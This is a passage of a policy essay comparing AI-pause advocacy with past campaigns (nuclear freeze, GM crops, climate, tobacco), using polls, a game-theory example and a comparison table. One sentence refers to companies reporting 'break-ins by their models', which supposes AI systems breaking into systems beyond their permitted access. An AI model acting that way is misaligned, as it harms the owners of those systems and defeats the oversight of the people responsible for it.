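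The people who would lose from a pause are also fairly few and know who they are, so they can organise, as the donors to Leading the Future have done. Everyone, including people not yet born, would share the benefit of a smaller chance of catastrophe, and nobody could identify whose lives the pause had saved. Tobacco campaigners faced a similar imbalance and eventually won, but they had several decades and a growing number of non-smokers who disliked the smell of smoke.

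Requests that cost companies less largely avoid this objection. A company that must report a serious incident within 72 hours needs some staff to do it, but doesn't have to change its business. Cost helps explain why New York and California have passed disclosure laws while no legislature has passed a pause.

### Would a pause put China ahead?

Marriage and tobacco laws could work in one place without being adopted everywhere. Massachusetts let same-sex couples marry without Texas's agreement, and Canada recognised Windsor's marriage years before the United States did. Tobacco laws gave American waiters cleaner air even if cigarette companies sold more abroad. But if American laboratories stopped training advanced AI models and Chinese laboratories did not, the danger might continue under another government. Trump gives this as his reason for resisting a slowdown.

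The *Politico* poll shows how much the objection can matter. In it, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. A pause was 17 points ahead when the alternative was simply the benefits of AI, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and "potentially fall behind". Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead.

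Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important, which looks more favourable to a pause. But AP-NORC asked people to rate each aim separately, so they could support human control of AI without giving anything up for it. Opponents of a pause will make voters weigh human control against competing with China, so campaigners should plan for the divided public in the *Politico* poll.

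Seth (2026) reports in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that more than a third of Americans in a Pew survey named China as the world leader in AI. The belief that the United States has no lead to protect could make a pause seem reckless, or make the race seem less worth running.

Suppose two rival countries each value being alone in front at 10 points, being alone behind at minus 10, and a catastrophe at minus 1,000. If either or both continue, the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If both stop, it is zero. The values are invented, but they show when a government would want to stop:

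- If the rival continues, stopping costs 10 points and does not remove the danger, so it is better to continue.
- If the rival stops, continuing is worth 10 − 1,000*p* and stopping is worth 0, so it is better to stop once *p* is above 1 percent.

If the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent, each country would continue whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1 percent, it becomes an assurance game, in which each country would stop if it were sure the other would. A government that valued the lead at 100 points would need to believe the chance was above 10 percent before it would stop on that assurance.

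This rivalry makes the task harder than any the marriage campaign faced, because both Americans and the Chinese government must be convinced of the danger, and each country needs a way to check that the other has stopped. The example simplifies the danger by assuming that catastrophe is as likely with one country racing as with two. If competition makes both countries careless, a pause by even one would make the world somewhat safer. But if the US government thinks Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, it has another reason to keep racing.

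Control of chips weakens the objection in two ways. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, most of them made by one American company, Nvidia. A country that could keep those chips from its rivals could slow down without quickly losing its lead. Inspectors can also count chips because they are physical objects, which is why Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on finding and monitoring them. Arms control offers some precedents for such inspections.

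But engineers also learn to do more with the same chips. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a rival with a quarter of the computing that today's best model required could match that model in two years. Chip controls would then only delay the rival. Beijing may also be less willing to admit American inspectors while Washington is trying to cut off its chip supply, so Sanders's treaty and Bannon's quarantine are difficult to pursue together, even though both depend on chips.

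Some slowing is possible without an international agreement. A country that is ahead can delay by as much as its lead before it falls behind, though it may not know how large that lead is. In August 2026, five members of the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of American development at home, so even these forecasters, who expect very capable AI soon, do not think domestic rules must wait for China. Rivalry is also a poor argument against a law that only makes companies report break-ins by their models, because such a law does not stop anyone from training new ones.

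## Do other campaigns resemble AI risk more closely?

Unlike marriage campaigners, opponents of nuclear weapons had to ask a rival power to act at the same time as the United States. They were also trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened, as AI advocates are. Two other campaigns resemble AI advocacy in different ways. Europeans who opposed genetically modified (GM) crops won without being able to name anyone the crops had hurt. Climate campaigners have spent decades warning of harm that is spread across the world and lies partly in the future.

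### The scientists who built the bomb

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, tried to control nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. He urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In July 1945, three weeks before American forces bombed Hiroshima, he and dozens of colleagues on the American bomb project petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the weapon on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving it a chance to accept them.

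After the war, scientists from the project asked Congress to put civilians rather than the army in charge of atomic energy, and Congress did so in 1946. Many also wanted an international body to control the technology. The American government proposed a version of that idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations the same year, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports several explanations, including early Cold War tension and American secrecy. One of the works she reviews argues that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. AI proposals that would preserve an American lead, such as Bannon's quarantine of China, invite the same reaction.

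The scientists' warnings had less influence after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A committee under Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the American bomb, advised against building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nobody could say that Oppenheimer didn't understand the weapon or that he was trying to promote it. Officials agreed that the hydrogen bomb was terrible, but thought it would be worse if only the Soviet Union had one. Politicians give Amodei much the same answer when they say that the United States must not lose the race to China.

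Opponents of nuclear weapons did better when they could point to a harm that had already begun. Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Researchers in St. Louis then collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing anywhere except underground. The treaty protected children from fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests. AI advocates who hope that present harms will lead to larger reforms might likewise win limits on those harms while the larger risk remains.

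### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young arms control researcher, published a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Some peace groups had been asking the United States to stop by itself, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries. Cortright (2022) adds in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the proposal let ordinary citizens join a debate that specialists had dominated.

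That November, 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted on the proposal and 59 backed it, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Reagan carried 33 of the towns, and 30 of those also backed the freeze, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

The International Disarmament Institute estimates that between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, in what was then the largest political demonstration in the country's history. That autumn, voters approved a nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it, and five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent. Navigator found almost as much support for regulating AI in October 2026, but no AI protest has drawn a crowd close to the size of the one in New York.

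Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and support for the campaign was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982. This should reassure AI advocates who worry that opponents will call their support manufactured, though few have backing from churches, city councils and unions comparable to the freeze campaign's.

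The campaign did much worse in Congress. Forsberg had planned to spend several years winning over interest groups and the public before entering electoral politics, but sympathetic members introduced resolutions in 1982 and the organisers felt they had to support them. On 4 May 1983 the House passed one by 278 votes to 149. According to Voteview's summary, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the resolution called for an immediate freeze but said that nothing in it should prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement.

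Opponents had used 42 hours of debate to add such clauses. One amendment would cancel any freeze that did not lead to arms reductions within a "reasonable" time. The Republican leader Bob Michel boasted that the "pure 'freeze' has lost" and compared the resolution to 50 pounds of jello (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). Reagan welcomed the amendment in a statement the day after the vote (Reagan Library, 1983). The resolution was non-binding in any case (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Edward Kennedy's version (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

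The freeze was about as easy to explain as same-sex marriage but much harder to draft as legislation. Legislators could vote for a freeze while supporting amendments that removed its substance. A ban on superintelligence could be weakened in the same way, particularly if members of Congress want to vote for it before its supporters have agreed on a definition.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. Maar thinks politicians had weakened the campaign by using its popularity while compromising on its content. He also blames the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered frightened voters a different way to feel safe. By the late 1980s the campaign had almost vanished from public view, though its organisation survived by merging with another peace group.

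### What did the freeze change?

No American president negotiated a freeze, so any claim that the movement succeeded rests on later treaties. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate their land-based medium-range missiles, and larger cuts followed in 1991. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. He points out that Reagan began saying "a nuclear war cannot be won" in April 1982, soon after the freeze reached Congress. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

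Memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library show that the White House took the campaign seriously. One adviser wrote in April 1982 that neutralising the campaign completely would be "exceedingly difficult" and that officials should perhaps avoid deriding its supporters. Another argued that the administration would have to adopt the word "freeze" to win any of them over. The memos are good evidence that protest changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it affected the treaties, because a president can soften his language to keep his policy.

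In *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) reviews a book that credits activists with helping to end the Cold War. He thinks the book exaggerates their influence on arms control, and argues that Reagan rejected both the freeze campaign's goal and its strategy. Reagan wanted to eliminate medium-range missiles, and he sent hundreds of new ones to Europe that he could then trade away. The dates partly support Griffith. In November 1981, seven months before the New York rally, Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles, but very large crowds had already marched against them in Europe.

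Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protest made Reagan's change of direction 20 to 40 percentage points more likely and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. These figures are a sympathetic reader's guess, since Harrison spent only a few hours on the case and has taken part in AI protests himself. It is plausible, though, that protest had a smaller effect on the treaties. A president can change his speeches on his own, but a treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted one, and campaigners in New York had no control over Gorbachev's rise to power.

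### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many people object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help, and Hatz lists the usual reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima. This last difference matters most for campaigners. The nuclear war that freeze supporters feared had not happened, but Hiroshima, Nagasaki and their survivors had shown people what it would be like.

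Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases don't match closely. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help identify plans that are likely to fail, or make an ambitious proposal respectable because serious people once considered something similar. The Baruch Plan does all three for AI. Its failure suggests why a rival might reject the next such plan, and it shows that the American government was willing in 1946 to discuss giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

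Her review is more useful for judging treaties than campaigns. She included only works that make recommendations about AI, so she would have left out a historian who studied the bomb and had none to make. Most of the 43 works concern what governments should do, such as whether to create an inspection agency, and few cover how anyone outside government could make them do it.

### GM crops in Europe

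The European campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging case for AI advocates. In the mid-1990s, biotechnology companies expected farmers everywhere to adopt the new seeds quickly. By 1999 the European Union had stopped approving them.

For a longer study of this campaign, Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours reading its history and surveyed six expert historians. He chose it because it had no equivalent of Hiroshima or the Fukushima nuclear accident. Opponents feared that the crops would poison people or damage the countryside, but no disaster had shown that they could.

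Public opinion on GM food still moved quickly. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) compares European surveys from 1996 and 1999. Opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 28 to 53 percent in Belgium. In the Netherlands it rose only three points, to 25 percent. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States took more than a decade to rise 25 points, as Belgian opposition to GM food did in three years.

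Harrison attributes much of this to trigger events, widely reported shocks that draw attention to a problem. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first GM crops reached Europe the same year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. Neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM food, but they gave Europeans reasons to distrust official assurances about food and to feel that biologists were going too far.

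Researchers disagree about how news coverage of GM food affected public opinion. Mohorčich cites George Gaskell's finding that countries with more coverage became more hostile to GM food, whether or not the coverage was negative. Harrison thinks the tone mattered more than the amount. If Gaskell's finding applied to AI, any publicity about AI would help AI risk advocates, and the enormous coverage of the past few years, including favorable coverage, should have turned many people against AI.

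Supermarkets were also a convenient target for activists. In March 1998 Iceland, a British chain, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and almost every large European food retailer followed. Shoppers lost very little, because the crops had been designed to save farmers money and did not taste better. A company that gave up AI, by contrast, would lose a tool many of its staff use every day.

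The campaign then needed governments to act. Green parties were in several governing coalitions by the late 1990s, and member states could impose national bans on crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter. The resulting moratorium had no legal basis, but it lasted until 2004, and European farmers still grow only one GM crop. Harrison estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely.

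Opponents in New Zealand had similar fears, and a temporary moratorium was already in place. Their protests collapsed after they tried and failed to make it permanent, according to Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come*. In Britain, protest peaked in 1999 and then faded because the government had backed away from commercial planting. British campaigners could blame a state that had misled the public about BSE, an advantage New Zealanders mostly lacked.

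The campaign against GM foods succeeded, although the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. AI advocates can learn from the campaign's methods, but its success shows that the public can turn against a technology quickly, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

### Which of Harrison's judgements still hold?

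Harrison wrote his study in 2023, when AI protests were new. He thought the lack of political allies outweighed every reason for optimism, since no party or prominent politician in power supported a pause. Sanders and Casar have since introduced a bill that would impose one, and Bannon has signed a call for a prohibition. This support weakens Harrison's conclusion but does not yet overturn it. AI advocates' most committed allies are legislators and a broadcaster, whereas the European Greens sat in cabinets. The American president also calls the danger a hoax.

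He also judged that AI companies were spending less on politics than the biotechnology industry had, but this is no longer true. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, just one of the AI industry's political operations, started with about $100 million. The midterm results suggest that money on this scale is not decisive, which was Harrison's larger point about GM crops.

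In 2023 he could find no trigger event for AI, but he suggested that one might come from safety researchers going on strike or from mass redundancies. Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face fit his description well, and AI rose among voters' priorities in the same months. Both events are also more directly connected to the danger than Dolly was to GM food.

He needs a new argument for doubting that pressure on companies would work. He thought boycotts would fail because AI laboratories were losing money and did not care about short-term profit, but companies preparing to sell shares have to care what investors think. A boycott would still be difficult because people would have to give up something they find useful.

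Harrison doubted that American states would push each other towards stricter rules the way European countries had. New York has since copied much of California's law and added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. But he was mainly thinking of limits on training, which a company could escape by moving to Texas, and no state has tried to impose such limits.

### Climate change and the making of a party line

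Oil companies knew about global warming long before most of the public did. In 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black told the company's executives that burning fossil fuels was probably changing the climate. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that most of the projections Exxon's scientists made over the next quarter-century were accurate. In public the company stressed the uncertainty, much as cigarette makers had.

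Reporters published many of Exxon's internal papers on climate change in 2015. By then most Americans' views on the subject followed their party, so the papers reached fewer undecided people than the tobacco documents did in 1994.

Climate change once divided Democrats and Republicans much less than it does now. In 1988 George H.W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. In 2021 the gap was about 50 points, with roughly four-fifths of Democrats and three-tenths of Republicans holding that view.

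Jon Krosnick and colleagues recorded an early stage of this when they surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's White House campaigned for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. Overall opinion barely moved, but the gap between committed Democrats and committed Republicans widened within months, mostly because Democrats became more certain that the world was warming. If AI follows the same course, Trump's attack on safety fears could divide the public without changing the average poll result much, and advocates who watched only the average would miss the division.

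Agreement in Washington helped climate campaigners less than one might expect. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that exempted developing countries such as China. Senators could vote for that whether or not they cared about the climate. The 99 to 1 vote against the AI moratorium was similarly broad and hard to interpret.

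Unlikely allies did not stop the split either. Newt Gingrich, who later joined the campaign for shorter sentences, appeared with the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in a 2008 advertisement and agreed that the country must act on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called that appearance one of the dumbest things he had done. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. Allies who join before their party has taken a position can leave once it does, and Bannon could too.

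The climate campaign eventually won a large law in 2022, when Democrats passed about $370 billion of spending and tax credits for clean energy and related measures with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of it. This weakens the case for letting AI safety become a Democratic cause. The marriage campaign could rely mainly on one party because the Supreme Court made its victory hard to reverse, but a pause on AI would have to survive every election for as long as the danger lasted.

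Britain's main parties agreed on climate policy for longer. In 2019 a Conservative government committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, shortly after the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of central London. Harrison thinks protest made specific British emissions policies of that year 40 to 70 percentage points more likely. But in 2025 the Conservatives' leader promised to repeal the country's main climate law, so the agreement may only have taken longer to break down.

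In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner draws lessons for AI safety, including one about targets. The climate movement had asked governments to limit warming to 1.5°C, and many people came to see that number as a cliff edge, though scientists had never described it that way. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. AI advocates who tell the public that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 risk the same embarrassment in 2028 if it hasn't arrived by then, even if the danger is real.

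The same essay argues that a crisis alone is unlikely to bring about the change advocates want. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 killed many people but led to little change. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, the essay argues that rapid change also needs a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use, and that AI safety has plenty of ideas but no broad movement. The campaign against GM crops fits this account, because activists had been organising for years before BSE made people listen. However, the ease of switching may explain at least as much. A shopper frightened by BSE could immediately buy different food, whereas fossil fuels are much harder to replace because they supply more than four-fifths of the world's energy.

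AI is easier to restrain than fossil fuels in one respect, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems while billions of people burn fuel. But nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would let a country stop racing to build it and still make money. Solar power gives countries cheaper electricity than coal, and China, which once resisted binding climate targets, now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels.

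### Six campaigns side by side

| | Party lines at the start | Identified victims | Bounded ask | Industry or official insiders | Could one country act alone? | Who bore the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage equality | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None to speak of | Yes | Almost nobody | Won |
| Sentencing reform | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Some police and prosecutors backed it | Yes | Prosecutors lost leverage | Won in part |
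| Tobacco control | Unclear | Yes, though juries blamed smokers | No | Companies hid what they knew | Yes | Industry, smokers, farmers | Won slowly |
| Nuclear freeze | Unclear | From 1945, not from the war it feared | Simple, but needed a treaty | Scientists warned openly | No | Arms makers and the military | No freeze, disputed influence |
| GM crops in Europe | Varied by country | No | Yes, a halt to approvals | Companies called the crops safe | Yes | Seed companies | Won quickly |
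| Climate, United States | Unclear | Few at first | No | Companies cast doubt on what they knew | Only in part | Almost everyone | Partial, then reversed |

None of these campaigns began with settled party lines, so the lack of them cannot explain why some did better than others. Identified victims helped several campaigns, but opponents of GM crops won without any. Tobacco campaigners did not need a limited demand, and freeze campaigners had a simple one but did not get it. So three of the sceptics' four differences look less serious than they did at first. The fourth, openness about the danger, is hard to judge from this table. Only the bomb's builders were as open as AI executives are now, and they lost most of their arguments.

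The column on acting alone fits the results best. The four campaigns that could win in one country or region got much of what they wanted, and the two that depended on rival countries did not. That would make China a bigger obstacle for AI advocates than anything on the sceptics' list.

With six cases, though, a neat pattern can easily arise by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each campaign had some feature, the six tosses could come out in 64 ways. In two of those, the feature would separate the four winners from the two losers perfectly: either all the winners and none of the losers would have it, or the reverse. The chance of a perfect fit is therefore about 3 percent for one feature. For the five features in the table that vary between campaigns, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is about 15 percent.

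The features also overlap. The freeze and climate campaigns needed other countries' help, but they also took on a superpower's defence policy and the world's main source of energy, so they might have struggled even if one country could have acted alone. Whether a campaign succeeded is a matter of judgement too, and anyone who accepts Wittner's account would count the freeze as a success, which would remove the pattern. The six campaigns aren't a fair sample either, since advocates picked the original three because they won.

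A seventh case shows how a campaign can succeed even when it needs other countries to act. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals. Harrison credits activists with some influence on the early bans and less on the treaty. He notes that DuPont, a leading manufacturer, stood to profit from substitutes.

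He also cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion by carrying out the protocol alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Each country that cut its CFCs reduced the damage whatever other countries did. But if a single reckless developer could cause an AI catastrophe, a country that stopped alone might gain very little.
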